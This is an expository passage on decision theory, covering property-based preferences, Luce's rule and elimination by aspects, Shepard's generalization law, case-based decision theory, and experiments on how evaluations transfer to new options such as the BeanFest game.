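| Healthy | Sweet healthy ∼ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ∼ plain unhealthy |
| Sweet and healthy | Sweet healthy ≻ plain healthy ≻ sweet unhealthy ≻ plain unhealthy |

Suppose she has been thinking only about sweetness, and then a leaflet at the doctor's makes "healthy" salient as well. The plain healthy cake rises from joint last to second, and the sweet unhealthy cake falls from joint first to third. The sweet healthy cake is now alone in first place, and the plain unhealthy cake is alone in last. Only one of the six pairs of cakes reverses, the sweet unhealthy cake against the plain healthy one. Two ties break in favour of the healthier cake, and the other three pairs keep their order.

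Two axioms lie behind the model:

- If two options have the same salient properties, the agent is indifferent between them.
- If further properties become salient, but neither of two options has any of them, her preference between those two options doesn't change.

The second axiom implies that the leaflet can't affect her preference for the sweet unhealthy cake over the plain unhealthy one, because neither cake has the new property of being healthy.

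Dietrich and List prove that an agent's preferences satisfy both axioms if and only if they are property-based. The theorem's one condition is that whenever two motivational states are possible, so is the state containing just the properties they share. Without it, an agent could satisfy both axioms and still have no consistent weighing relation. Suppose one option has properties P and Q, another has P and R, and a third has none of these. When P and Q are salient, P is the only salient property of the option with P and R, and the agent prefers that option to the third. When P and R are salient, P is the only salient property of the option with P and Q, but the agent prefers the third option to it. Her weighing relation would have to rank P alone both above and below having no salient properties. The axioms would rule out this pair of preferences if a state with only P salient were possible.

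For the diner with two plates, the first axiom partly fills the role that Broome gave to justifiers. If the colour of the plate isn't salient to her, she must be indifferent between the plates. But if it is salient, then under the model she can rank one first and the other last, even without a good reason.

The theorem also puts almost no constraints on the weighing relation. Seven yes-or-no properties make 2⁷ = 128 combinations, enough to give each of 100 dishes a different one, and a weighing relation can put those combinations in any order. However, the model has testable consequences if we add assumptions. For example, Dietrich and List point out that if people never attend to more than three properties at once, they can't sort options into more than 2³ = 8 levels.

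### Schwarz's objections

In *Dietrich and List on reasons*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes Dietrich and List's model as a rebranded version of multi-attribute utility theory, which he likes, with some added flexibility. He isn't convinced that the flexibility is useful. Dietrich and List want it to explain framing effects, like the one in Tversky and Kahneman's disease experiment. Schwarz objects that the model would then have to distinguish properties so finely that an outcome might no longer determine which properties it has. This objection seems hasty, since Dietrich and List define properties by their descriptions, and one outcome can have both "200 saved" and "400 dead" while the wording of the question makes only one of them salient.

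Schwarz also argues that the model can explain choices that depend on the menu, like Erna's refusal of the last apple, without varying salience. We can keep the list of properties fixed and describe the options in enough detail to include politeness. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Reason-based choice and context-dependence*, also allow this kind of explanation, because their salient properties can include "context-related" ones that an option has only in a particular setting.

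His more troublesome objection is that Dietrich and List never give an informative account of what makes a property salient. Suppose someone prefers coffee to peppermint tea because of the taste, and the coffee comes in red cups and the tea in blue ones. We would also predict her choice correctly if we said that the only salient property was the colour of the cup. But if we swap the cups, someone who cares about taste will stay with the coffee, while someone who cares about colour will switch to the tea. Dietrich and List say that their theory can predict choices in unobserved contexts because properties can recombine in new ways, and swapping the cups is a simple case of this. We can learn from the swap which property is salient to her, but we still don't have an account of what salience is.

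Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, say that people's motivating reasons determine their preferences, which suggests defining the salient properties as the agent's reasons. Schwarz objects that many ordinary reasons don't fit this definition. Rain is a good reason to carry an umbrella, but it rains whether you carry one or not, and you probably don't value the rain. You value staying warm and dry, which an umbrella helps you do when it rains. He concludes that some reasons concern what ultimately matters to a person, while others are evidence that an option will bring it about.

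This matters for transfer because evaluations can change together without any change in what a person cares about. A forecast of rain makes an umbrella and a raincoat more attractive and a picnic less attractive to someone who cares about staying dry as much as she did yesterday. A bad risotto may lower a diner's rating of the gnocchi either because it taught her something about the kitchen or because it put her off mushrooms. Dietrich and List argue that not all changes in preference come from new information. They describe a man fighting an alcohol addiction who stays out of a bar because he predicts that, once inside, the tempting properties of wine would become salient and reverse his preference against drinking, even though he doesn't expect to learn anything new about wine.

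### When properties interact

The additive formula assumes that a property contributes the same amount wherever it appears. Dietrich and List call their version of this assumption for rankings separability. A weighing relation is separable if adding the same properties to two combinations never changes which of them ranks higher. To get separability, they replace their second axiom with a stronger one, under which the preference between two options doesn't change when further properties become salient, as long as the options either both have or both lack each of those properties. They also assume that every subset of a possible motivational state is possible. The weighing relation for the four cakes is separable, since sweetness improves healthy and unhealthy cakes alike.

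But Dietrich and List don't require separability in general, because the effect of one property may depend on the others. Suppose someone loves sweet cakes but finds sweetened health food disgusting, so her weighing relation is {sweet} > {healthy} > ∅ > {sweet, healthy}. Her preferences satisfy both original axioms. When both properties are salient, sweetness moves an unhealthy cake from third place to first and a healthy one from second place to last. If we inferred from her choices among unhealthy cakes that she likes sweetness, we would wrongly predict her choices among healthy ones.

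Interaction can also stop transfer. Return to the diner whose risotto was worth 30 instead of 50, and suppose she decides that mushrooms and cream are each fine but don't go together. We can represent this by adding a term to her utility function:

u(x) = 30m + 20c + 35l + 25p + k·m·c

Each of m, c, l and p is 1 if the dish contains mushrooms, cream, lemon or pastry, and 0 if it doesn't, so the last term matters only for dishes with both mushrooms and cream. Its coefficient k starts at 0, and the meal changes it to −20. The risotto falls to 30 + 20 − 20 = 30, as before. The mushroom tart stays at 55, the lemon cream at 55 and the lemon tart at 60. The diner has learned something about mushrooms and cream together, which carries over to other dishes with both, such as a creamy mushroom soup, but not to dishes with only one of them.

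Philosophers have argued about whether this sort of interaction is the exception or the rule. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore claimed that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts, and called such wholes organic unities. For example, he thought that a beautiful object has little value if nobody is aware of it, and awareness has little value on its own, but the two together are very valuable. To use invented numbers, the parts might be worth 1 each and the whole 50.

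Moore nevertheless held that a part keeps the same intrinsic value in every whole it belongs to. The extra 48 points belong to the combination, much as the −20 belongs to mushrooms with cream. If we came to think that the object had no value of its own, we would subtract 1 point from every whole that contains it. Whether we should also revise the 48 points, which make up most of the value, is a separate question.

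Jonathan Dancy goes further in *Ethics Without Principles* (2004), defending holism about reasons, the view that a feature that counts in favour of something in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. If a thing looks red to you, that is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if you know you have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it's a reason to believe the thing is blue. Dancy thinks reasons for action work in the same way. Having borrowed a book from someone is usually a reason to return it to him, but perhaps not if he stole it from a library. If Dancy is right, knowing what a property contributes in one case doesn't guarantee that it will contribute the same in the next.

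Defenders of stable contributions, such as Roger Crisp, reply that these examples don't state the reasons in full. The underlying reason to return the book may be that it belongs to the lender, which isn't true of a stolen book. On this view, if something looks red to a person with normal eyesight, that always counts in favour of believing it is red. Dancy would say that normal eyesight is a background condition that allows the reason to count, not part of the reason itself. This dispute matters little for transfer, because on either account you have to check that the condition holds in the new case before carrying anything over from the old one.

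The reply also limits transfer, because the more conditions we build into a property, the fewer options have it, and the less a change in its value can spread. With ten yes-or-no properties, an additive utility function needs ten weights. If we allow every possible interaction, it needs 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023, one for each combination, and can then fit any set of values. Someone who believes that properties make stable contributions can therefore always find some description on which they do. But with that many weights, the agent could learn about each combination separately, which is item-by-item valuation for any options that differ in even one property. It is harder to tell whether a short list of properties and interactions is enough to describe what people value.

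### Two buses and a car

Shared properties also affect how people choose when similar options are available at the same time. People often make different choices when they face the same options again, so psychologists and economists model the probability of each choice. In 1959, the psychologist Duncan Luce published a simple rule, which Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer (2014), in *Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization*, take as their starting point. Each option s has a positive value v(s), and the probability of choosing it from a set A is its share of the total:

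P(s from A) = v(s) / (sum of v(t) for every option t in A)

The ratio between the probabilities of two options then does not depend on what else is available, which is a form of the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The economist Gérard Debreu identified the problem with Luce's rule in 1960. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) gives the usual version. A commuter chooses between a car and a blue bus with probability 1/2 each. The bus company then adds a red bus, identical apart from its colour, which the commuter doesn't care about. She is equally likely to choose either bus when those are the only options, so all three options have the same value under Luce's rule, and each gets a probability of 1/3. Adding the red bus has lowered the chance that she drives from 1/2 to 1/3. It would be more sensible for the car to keep its 1/2 and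 for each bus to get 1/4.

Luce still recommended his axiom in 1977 as a "canon of probabilistic rationality". *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (2020) supports him by proving that the axiom is equivalent to a standard consistency condition on choices combined with one on probabilities. One could also defend Luce by counting the two buses as a single option, which restores the car's probability to 1/2. But this defence makes the problem one of deciding what counts as a single option, and it works only if the commuter is completely indifferent to colour. If she cares about it even slightly, the buses are two very similar options.

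Amos Tversky's 1972 model of elimination by aspects can handle this case. Kohli and Jedidi (2015) set out the procedure in *Error Theory for Elimination by Aspects*. An aspect is a feature that an option has or lacks, and each aspect has a weight. The chooser picks an aspect at random, with probability proportional to its weight, and eliminates every option that lacks it. She repeats this until one option is left, ignoring any aspect that all the remaining options share.

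Suppose the aspect "car" has weight 1, "bus" has weight 0.9, and "red" and "blue" have weight 0.1 each. Each vehicle's aspects add up to 1, so the commuter still chooses evenly between the car and either bus alone. When all three are available, the weights total 2.1:

- With probability 1/2.1, she picks "car" and drives.
- With probability 0.9/2.1, she picks "bus", which eliminates the car, and the two colours then have an equal chance of deciding between the buses.
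- With probability 0.1/2.1 for each colour, she picks "red" or "blue" and takes that bus immediately.

The car therefore gets 0.476 and each bus gets 0.262. More generally, if colour accounts for a share c of a bus's total weight, the probability of driving is 1/(2 + c). This probability approaches 1/2 as colour's share falls to zero, and reaches Luce's 1/3 when the buses have nothing in common. *Decision Making under Dual-System Thinking* (2026) treats the bus problem as a serious limitation of Luce's framework and covers the same range using two cognitive systems that rank the options in opposite orders instead.

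Elimination by aspects also predicts more consistent choices than Luce's rule when one option is the other plus a small bonus. The lecture slides *Heuristic Choice Models* give the example of a trip to Paris worth 1,000 and the same trip with an extra dollar, worth 1,001. Under Luce's rule, each is chosen about half the time. Under elimination by aspects, the shared trip drops out and only the dollar is left, so the chooser always takes the trip with the dollar. But if the alternative is a trip to Rome worth 1,000, the chooser takes the Paris trip with the dollar with probability 1001/2001, barely more than half.

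This certainty can be a weakness. Gul and colleagues describe a traveller who is equally interested in two destinations and doesn't care which airline she flies with. One airline serves both destinations and another serves only the first. She always picks the larger airline when she wants the second destination and picks it half the time when she wants the first, so she picks it three times out of four overall. They show that no version of elimination by aspects comes close to the full pattern of choices in this example. Their own "attribute rule" fits it, because the traveller picks an attribute and then chooses at random among the options that have it. If she picks the first destination, she doesn't go on to eliminate the smaller airline for not serving the second.

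All of this concerns choice among similar options, not transfer. When the red bus arrives, the commuter values the car and the blue bus as she did before, and only the probabilities of choosing them change. Transfer would require a change in the weights. Suppose colour has a negligible weight, "car" and "bus" both have weight 1, and a pleasant ride on the blue bus raises the weight of "bus" to 2. The probability of driving falls from 1/2 to 1/3, and the probability of taking the red bus, which she has never ridden, rises from 1/4 to 1/3. But Luce's rule gives the same probabilities for a commuter who has just seen the red bus arrive and whose values haven't changed.

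## Valuing options by their similarity to past cases

A diner can judge an unfamiliar dish by recalling similar dishes and how much she enjoyed them, without working out what she thinks of mushrooms, cream and pastry separately. More similar dishes should presumably count for more, so we need to know how quickly the influence of a past experience fades as similarity decreases.

### Shepard's law

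The psychologist Roger Shepard (1987), in *Toward a Universal Law of Generalization for Psychological Science*, gave the best-known answer. A pigeon that has learned to peck at a green light for food will sometimes peck at a yellower one. How often it does so depends on how far apart the two colours are in a "psychological space", a map on which things the animal treats alike lie close together. If d is the distance between them, the probability that the response carries over is roughly

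g(d) = e^(−kd)

where k sets how fast the curve falls. If a response carries over half the time at a distance of 1, it carries over a quarter of the time at 2 and an eighth of the time at 3. The curve is a generalisation gradient.

Physical measurements don't give the right distances. Red and violet light are at opposite ends of the visible spectrum, but people find them fairly similar. Shepard therefore worked out the distances from behaviour, using multidimensional scaling. This method takes data on how alike people or animals treat each pair of things, and finds a map with as few dimensions as possible on which more similar pairs lie closer together. It assumes that similarity falls with distance, but not that it falls exponentially. Shepard (2001), in *Perceptual-cognitive universals as reflections of the world*, shows colour data from both pigeons and people that lie close to exponential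 curves. Cheng (2000), in *Shepard's Universal Law Supported by Honeybees in Spatial Generalization*, found that honeybees follow the law when they generalise about the distance and direction of a landmark.

Shepard argues that generalisation is an inference that two things are of the same kind, not a failure to tell them apart. On this view, the pigeon can peck at the yellower light without mistaking it for the green one. Similarly, someone who has safely eaten a red apple has good reason to think a green one is edible too, even though they can easily see the difference. Shepard assumes that things of one kind occupy a connected region of psychological space, the "consequential region". After one good apple, the learner knows that the region includes that apple, but not its size or boundaries. The chance that a response carries over to a new object is the chance that the region includes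 that object too.

A one-dimensional example shows why the curve flattens. Imagine berries arranged along a line by colour, with the edible ones in one unbroken stretch. A bird has eaten one good berry, which is equally likely to come from any part of the stretch. If the stretch is L units long, the probability that it also includes a berry d units further along is 1 − d/L, or zero if d is more than L. For a known L, this probability falls in a straight line until it reaches zero, but the bird doesn't know L. If lengths of 2, 4 and 8 are equally likely, the average probability is 0.71 at a distance of 1, 0.42 at 2, 0.17 at 4 and 0.08 at 6. The curve is steep at first because the probability is falling for all three lengths, and it flattens because only the longest stretch can include the distant berries. Shepard showed that many different assumptions about the size of the region produce a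 nearly exponential curve. Shepard and Kannappan add that the curve should move towards the true probabilities as the learner finds out which other objects have the same consequence.

Most of the early evidence came from small sets of simple stimuli, such as geometric shapes and Morse code signals. Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues (2023), in *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli*, tested the law on photographs, using 120 images each of animals, fruits and vegetables. They took 214,200 similarity ratings for pairs of images from an existing dataset. They then collected another 390,819 judgements by asking 2,406 people in the United States how likely the animal in one image was to have a certain enzyme (which the researchers had made up) if the animal in another image had it. They used each set of judgements to place the images on a four-dimensional map, and then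 fitted curves relating the judgements to distance on the map. The table shows how much of the variation each curve accounts for.

| Judgements | Straight line | Quadratic | Exponential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of animals | 78.4% | 85.4% | 85.4% |
| Similarity of fruits | 44.1% | 56.3% | 57.5% |
| Similarity of vegetables | 50.9% | 63.3% | 64.5% |
| Enzyme in animals | 50.0% | 52.1% | 52.2% |
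| Enzyme in fruits | 30.1% | 31.6% | 32.0% |
| Enzyme in vegetables | 18.4% | 19.2% | 20.2% |

The exponential fits better than the straight line in every case, but only by about two percentage points in the enzyme judgements. The quadratic curve fits almost as well as the exponential, and also falls steeply at first and then more gently. (Marjieh and colleagues call this shape "concave", though mathematicians would call it convex.) The results therefore support a flattening curve much more strongly than they support an exponential in particular. The distances also come from the same judgements that the curves are fitted to, so some decline with distance is almost inevitable.

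Similarity ratings correlated with judgements about the enzyme at 0.71 for animals but only 0.36 for vegetables. Evidently people can find two vegetables alike without expecting them to share a hidden property. Judgements about enzymes also don't show how far a like or dislike spreads, so that needs separate experiments.

### Case-based decision theory

Shepard's law describes what a learner infers from one experience, but most decisions draw on several, some good and some bad. The economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler (1995) proposed case-based decision theory to combine these experiences.

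Case-based decision theory was intended for choices where standard decision theory is too hard to apply. Grosskopf, Sarin and Watson (2015), in *An Experiment on Case-Based Decision Making*, give the example of a manager hiring a computer technician. To calculate expected utilities, she would have to imagine everything that could happen with each applicant, including that a brilliant one is going through a painful divorce and keeps turning up late. It is much easier to read the references and judge how similar each applicant's last job was to this one.

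In the theory, a case is a problem q, the act a that the person chose and the result r. Facing a new problem p, she gives each act the value

U(a) = Σ s(p, q) × u(r)

where the sum covers all the remembered cases in which she chose a. The similarity function s measures how alike the two problems are, and u is the utility of the result. She then picks the act with the highest total.

Suppose act A earned a utility of 5 in a past problem whose similarity to the present one is 0.8, and −10 in a problem whose similarity is 0.2. Act B earned 3 in a problem whose similarity is 0.5. Then U(A) = 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × (−10) = 2 and U(B) = 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, so the decision maker chooses A. Gilboa and Schmeidler also proposed a version that averages by dividing each act's total by the sum of its similarities. A's value is then 2/(0.8 + 0.2) = 2 and B's is 1.5/0.5 = 3, so she chooses B.

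Adding favors options with more past cases, so a dish the diner has mildly enjoyed ten times can beat one she loved once. Averaging ignores how much evidence there is. B's average would still be 3 if its only case had a similarity of 0.01, and a case that dissimilar seems a poor reason to choose B.

When we add, the choice also depends on which result gets a utility of zero. Gilboa and Schmeidler interpret zero as the person's aspiration level, a result that leaves her neither pleased nor disappointed. If her aspiration level rises by H, we subtract H from the utility of every result, so U(A) = 2 − H and U(B) = 1.5 − 0.5H. She chooses A if H is below 1 and B if H is between 1 and 3. If H is above 3, both totals are negative, so she tries something new, because an act with no record has a value of zero. In standard expected utility theory, subtracting the same amount from every utility would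 not change her choice.

Someone with a low aspiration level may therefore settle for the first tolerable option and never find out whether a better one exists. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1996), in *Case-Based Optimization*, study a person who usually moves her aspiration level towards the best average result so far but occasionally raises it above that, which pushes her to experiment. If she faces the same problem repeatedly, she chooses optimally in the long run.

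In this version of the theory, experience carries over from one situation to another but not from one act to another. A bad risotto in one restaurant makes a diner less keen on risotto in similar restaurants. If she has never ordered gnocchi, the value she gives it stays at zero.

### Letting one act's record count for another

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1997), in *Act similarity in case-based decision theory*, found it implausible that people judge an option only by how that same option turned out before. Someone buying a house has probably never lived in it, but if she once owned another in the same neighbourhood, that experience will surely affect what she thinks of the new one. A shopper will judge a new product partly by the company's other products. A seller who can name any price will have tried almost none of the possible prices, so she has to learn about one price from offers she made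 at others.

Their revised formula includes every remembered case, whichever act the person chose in it:

U(a) = Σ s((p, a), (q, b)) × u(r)

Here b is the act she chose in the past problem q. The similarity function now compares pairs of problem and act, because the two can't always be compared separately. Driving on the left in New York is similar to driving on the right in London, although neither the acts nor the cities match.

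Suppose the diner remembers only one meal, a risotto with a utility of −6. If ordering the gnocchi tonight has a similarity of 0.5 to that meal and ordering the lemon tart has a similarity of 0.1, the gnocchi is worth −3 and the tart −0.6, so she orders the tart. If the risotto had been worth +6, the gnocchi would be worth 3 and the tart 0.6, and she would order the gnocchi. In general, someone who chooses this way prefers familiar options after good experiences and unfamiliar ones after bad experiences.

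An experimenter would count this as transfer, since the kitchen botched only the risotto. But in the formula, the gnocchi's value depends on the diner's memory of the meal, not on her current opinion of risotto. If she has eaten good risottos since, her opinion of risotto may have recovered, but her memory of the bad one still lowers the gnocchi's value.

We can't observe similarity directly, so Gilboa and Schmeidler show how to infer it from choices. They imagine keeping a person's past problems and acts fixed, changing the results, and asking how she would then rank her options. Their main assumption is additivity. If two sets of past results would each lead her to prefer a to b, then so would the set made by adding them together, result by result. They also assume that she can rank her options given any set of past results, that her rankings don't jump, and that she is indifferent between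 all her options if every past result was neutral. A more technical assumption is that for any order of any four options, some set of past results would lead her to rank them that way. This rules out a trader who ranks selling 200 shares between selling 100 and selling 300 whatever happened in the past. If all the assumptions hold, some similarity function makes the formula match her rankings. Gilboa and Schmeidler accept that additivity sometimes fails, and they don't claim that rationality requires it.

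However, her choices don't reveal the whole similarity function. If we add the same amount to one past case's similarity with every available option, her rankings stay the same. Her choices can therefore show that the bad risotto lowered the gnocchi's value to her more than the tart's, but not whether it lowered the tart's at all. The same problem arose with the diner who came to like two dishes less by the same amount.

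### Testing the theory on people

Grosskopf and colleagues tested the original version, without similarity between acts, on 133 students. Each student played a company that sells its product in 30 unrelated markets and chose to produce 50, 100, 150 or 200 units for each. For every market, the students saw four past scenarios, one for each level of production. Each scenario showed the profit made and five market conditions, such as wind and humidity. Coloured shapes replaced the actual values of the conditions so that students couldn't rely on what they knew about weather and shopping. The researchers measured similarity as the share of the five conditions on which a scenario matched the current market.

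In one market, the four scenarios had profits of 2,380, 3,880, 5,580 and 4,240. The first two matched the current market on three of the five conditions, and the last two matched on one. Multiplying each profit by the share of conditions matched gives 1,428, 2,328, 1,116 and 848, so the theory predicts that a student will copy the second scenario and produce 100 units. Grosskopf and colleagues compared this with a simpler rule, "Max", under which the student ignores similarity and copies the scenario with the highest profit, in this case producing 150 units.

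Some students learned their profit after each market and others only at the end. The table shows how many students each rule predicted well, among those who could see the current market's conditions.

| | Profits shown after each market (39 students) | Profits shown at the end (33 students) |
|---|---|---|
| Case-based theory right more often than chance | 31 | 32 |
| Case-based theory right more than half the time | 10 | 13 |
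| Max right more often than chance | 34 | 20 |
| Max right more than half the time | 8 | 3 |

The theory clearly did better than Max when students had to wait for their profits, but no better when they didn't. Even in the group that waited, it predicted more than two thirds of the choices for only 6 of the 33 students. Other students didn't see the current market's conditions, so they had nothing to compare the scenarios with. Their choices differed significantly from those of students who saw the conditions in only 13 or 14 of the 30 markets, depending on when they learned their profits. Grosskopf and colleagues note, though, that with so few students the test could easily miss real differences.

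The experiment also bears on whether people add or average similarity-weighted profits. Each level of production appeared in only one scenario, so averaging would divide each weighted profit by its own similarity and give back the original profit. This makes averaging equivalent to the Max rule, so the success of the case-based theory with delayed feedback is evidence for adding. But we can't tell whether the students weighed similarity against profit. They might have copied the most similar scenario, using profit only to break ties and avoid losses, and that rule makes the same prediction as the theory in all but three markets.

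Bleichrodt, Filko and colleagues (2017), in *Making Case-Based Decision Theory Directly Observable*, tested the version of the theory in which similar acts count. They asked 53 students in Rotterdam to choose between two bets on Dutch property prices. One would pay €3 plus €10 for each percentage point that house prices in South Holland rose over the next month. The other would pay the same for apartments in North Brabant. Before each choice, the students saw how fast prices had risen for other kinds of property, such as houses in North Holland. The researchers changed these figures from one choice to the next. At the start, they gave each student a sealed envelope containing a set of true figures, and they later paid out on the bet the student had chosen when shown those figures.

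One student saw that houses in North Holland had risen by 15.9% a year. She bet on South Holland when the figure for houses in Limburg was 19.1%, and on North Brabant when it was 20.6%, so the researchers took her to be indifferent at about 19.8%. The true figure for Limburg was 6%, which means that it took an extra 13.8 points to make her indifferent. Suppose that cutting the North Holland figure by 6.9 points would have had the same effect. We could then conclude that a point of growth in North Holland mattered twice as much to her choice as a point in Limburg. In this way, the researchers could measure the relative weights of past cases without assuming any particular formula for similarity. (A case's weight is its similarity to one bet minus its similarity to the other.)

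High growth for houses in North Holland made students favour the house in South Holland more, and high growth for apartments in Utrecht had about as strong an effect in favour of the apartment in North Brabant. High growth for houses in Limburg, which borders North Brabant, also favoured that apartment, but less strongly. Since the researchers set the growth figures, this is good evidence that the record of one investment can change people's preferences between others. The students were presumably forecasting prices, though, so the experiment doesn't show that they came to care about anything new.

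One of the formula's predictions failed. Each case is supposed to contribute separately to the total, so the relative weight of two cases shouldn't depend on what else the person remembers. Bleichrodt and colleagues call this separability. It held when they added the Limburg houses to the information about North Holland and Utrecht. But when they added the Utrecht apartments to the information about North Holland and Limburg, the weight of the Limburg houses changed (p = 0.007). They suggest that a house in Limburg seems close to North Brabant when compared with one in distant North Holland, and so favours the North Brabant apartment, but that once the list also includes an apartment, students notice that the Limburg property is a house, not an apartment.

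In a follow-up with 23 students, the researchers replaced the Limburg houses and Utrecht apartments with apartments in Limburg and Gelderland, which resembled the North Brabant apartment more clearly. This time, no prediction failed, and the rate at which students contradicted their earlier answers fell from 23.8% to 7%. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed a modest violation. The follow-up also left out the kind of case that had caused predictions to fail, which was similar to one bet in location and to the other in type.

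*Evaluating Case-based Decision Theory* (Pape and Kurtz, 2013) compares the theory with data on how people learn categories. In a classic task from 1961, people learn by trial and error to sort eight objects into two groups. Each object is a square or a triangle, dark or light, and large or small. The six sorting rules range from the easiest, where only one feature matters, to the hardest, where all three do. Pape and Kurtz wrote a program that chooses according to case-based decision theory, with a similarity function that falls exponentially with distance. With a perfect memory, the program learned much faster than people do and never made more than ten mistakes. It came closer to human performance when it recalled each past case with a probability of about 60–70% and had an aspiration level of 80–85% correct answers.

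The program learned the six rules in roughly the same order of difficulty as people, and did about equally well when similarity fell along other curves instead of an exponential. Adding and averaging produced similar error rates overall, but when the program averaged, it occasionally got stuck putting every object in the same group and was wrong half the time, which didn't look like human behaviour. ALCOVE, a psychological model that uses a neural network to store examples and learn which features to attend to, still matched people more closely. Its squared error on the original kind of objects was 0.06, compared with 0.17 for the case-based program.

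Pape and Kurtz also describe evidence from outside the laboratory. In a study of housing, Gayer, Gilboa and Lieberman (2007) found that similarity to past cases explained rents better than general rules did, but sale prices less well. Their explanation is that buyers think about reselling, and a rule is easier to communicate to the next buyer.

### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman argued in "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1972) that calling two things similar means almost nothing until we say in what respect. In his example of luggage at an airport, a bystander might group the bags by shape and colour, a pilot by weight, and a passenger by owner and destination, and none of them would be wrong.

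Counting shared properties doesn't show which things are more alike if any group of things can define a property. Suppose the world contains only a risotto, a gnocchi and a tart. The risotto and the gnocchi share two groups, one with just those two dishes and one with all three. The risotto and the tart also share two groups. With n things, any two share exactly 2ⁿ⁻² groups, so all pairs are equally similar by this count.

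If we can choose the similarity function freely, we can use a single bad risotto to justify any ranking of the other dishes, which is a serious problem for case-based decision theory. Gilboa and Schmeidler can reply that we infer similarity from choices, much as we infer utility, and that additivity still makes the theory testable, as Bleichrodt and colleagues showed. But if we judge the gnocchi similar to the risotto only because the diner now avoids both, that similarity doesn't explain why she avoids the gnocchi.

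Amos Tversky's account of similarity, published in 1977, makes the respects explicit. He represented each object as a set of features. If A and B are the features of objects a and b, then

s(a, b) = θ f(A and B) − α f(A but not B) − β f(B but not A)

where f measures how prominent a set of features is, and θ, α and β are positive weights. Grosskopf and colleagues used a simplified version with α and β set to zero.

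Unlike a distance, this kind of similarity can depend on the direction of the comparison. Suppose a diner knows six features of risotto and four features of an unfamiliar dish, and the two dishes have three features in common. If f counts features, θ = 1, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the similarity of the new dish to risotto is 3 − 0.5 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 2.2. The similarity of risotto to the new dish is 3 − 0.5 × 3 − 0.1 × 1 = 1.4. With these numbers in the formula for similar acts, a bad risotto lowers the value of the new dish more than a bad version of the new dish lowers the value of risotto. Psychologists have found such asymmetries in people's judgements of similarity, along with other violations of the rules that distances obey, and these findings are hard to reconcile with Shepard's maps.

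Tversky also found that how much a feature stands out depends on the other options. When he asked people which country was most similar to Austria, they tended to pick Sweden if the alternatives were Poland and Hungary, but Hungary if they were Sweden and Norway. Poland and Hungary were both communist, which drew attention to politics, while Sweden and Norway drew attention to geography. The apartment in Utrecht may have similarly drawn the Dutch students' attention to the type of property.

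Tversky's formula calculates similarity from features and their weights, but doesn't specify how to get either. ALCOVE partly solves this problem, and Pape and Kurtz borrowed its method for their program. The program gives each feature an attention weight, and a higher weight puts objects that differ in that feature further apart. If two objects differ only in colour and colour has a weight of 1, the distance between them is 1 and their similarity is e⁻¹, or 0.37. If the weight rises to 4, the distance doubles and the similarity falls to 0.14. At a weight of zero, the program treats them as identical. It learns the weights from its results. After a mistake, it tends to raise the weights of the features on which the current object differs from similar objects in memory, and after a success it lowers them.

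People seem to adjust their attention to features only when they can easily pick the features out. For objects that differ in shape, colour and size, the program fitted human data best when it adjusted its attention weights. For patches of colour that differ in hue, saturation and brightness, which are hard to perceive separately, it fitted best with fixed weights. A sorting rule that depends on two of the three features is usually the second easiest to learn with the objects but the second hardest with the patches of colour.

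The experimenters still chose the features in all these studies, so attention weights don't fully answer Goodman. Shepard would say that evolution has largely determined which features matter, because animals that grouped things in useless ways were more likely to eat something poisonous. This is plausible for colours and berries, but it is harder to see how evolution could have determined whether a house in Limburg is more like a house in South Holland or an apartment in North Brabant.

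## Judging new objects by their likeness to known good and bad ones

An unfamiliar dish may resemble both a dish the diner loved and one that made her ill. Gilboa and Schmeidler's formula for similar acts multiplies the utility of each remembered dish by its similarity to the new one, then adds the results. If the two old dishes are equally similar to the new one and have utilities of +10 and −10, the new dish gets a value of zero. Psychologists have tested whether people give good and bad memories equal weight, using objects that nobody has seen before.

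### The BeanFest game

Fazio, Eiser and Shook (2004), in *Attitude Formation Through Exploration*, used a computer game called BeanFest, in which players have to survive in a world that contains only beans. A player starts with 100 units of energy and loses one unit each turn. Every turn, a bean appears and she decides whether to eat it. Eating a good bean adds 10 units, and eating a bad one takes away 10. If she refuses a bean, she doesn't find out what it would have done. In the first experiment, 88 students played for a bonus of five cents per unit of energy left at the end.

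The beans come in ten shapes, from circular to oblong, and have between one and ten speckles, which makes 100 possible beans. Players saw 36 of them, three times each. These came from six regions of the 10 by 10 grid of shapes and speckles, three good and three bad. The researchers placed the regions so that neither shape nor number of speckles correlated with value. Players therefore couldn't rely on a rule such as "the more speckles, the better" and had to learn which combinations of shape and speckles were good.

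After the game, players judged 52 beans as good or bad without feedback. Half came from the game and half were new. The researchers scored "good" as +1 and "bad" as −1, so an average of zero means players gave the two answers equally often.

| New beans | Mean judgement | Share of "bad" answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer a bad bean | −0.43 | 72% |
| Equally far from a good and a bad bean | −0.22 | 61% |
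| Nearer a good bean | −0.08 | 54% |

The researchers reversed all the values for half of the players, so a new bean near a good region for one player was near a bad region for another. The gap of 0.35 between the top and bottom rows is therefore good evidence of transfer. Players correctly judged 77% of the bad beans from the game and 61% of the good ones. On the same scale, the bad beans averaged −0.54 and the good ones +0.22, a gap of 0.76, so a little under half of the difference carried over to the new beans.

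Players learned the bad beans better than the good ones, which Fazio and colleagues call the learning asymmetry. They also showed a generalisation asymmetry, tending to call new beans bad even when they were more like a known good bean than a known bad one.

We should expect some of this tendency if players had mistaken many good beans for bad ones. If players give both resemblances equal weight, a new bean halfway between beans that average −0.54 and +0.22 should get −0.16. The actual figure was −0.22, only slightly lower. Fazio and colleagues instead adjusted statistically for the learning asymmetry, and new beans as a whole still averaged −0.12, compared with −0.25 before the adjustment.

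### Why players learned the bad beans better

Fazio and colleagues suggest that the difference arises because players can correct some mistakes more easily than others, not because they pay more attention to bad outcomes. A player who wrongly thinks a bean is good will eat it and find out, but one who wrongly thinks a bean is bad will avoid it and so keep the mistaken belief.

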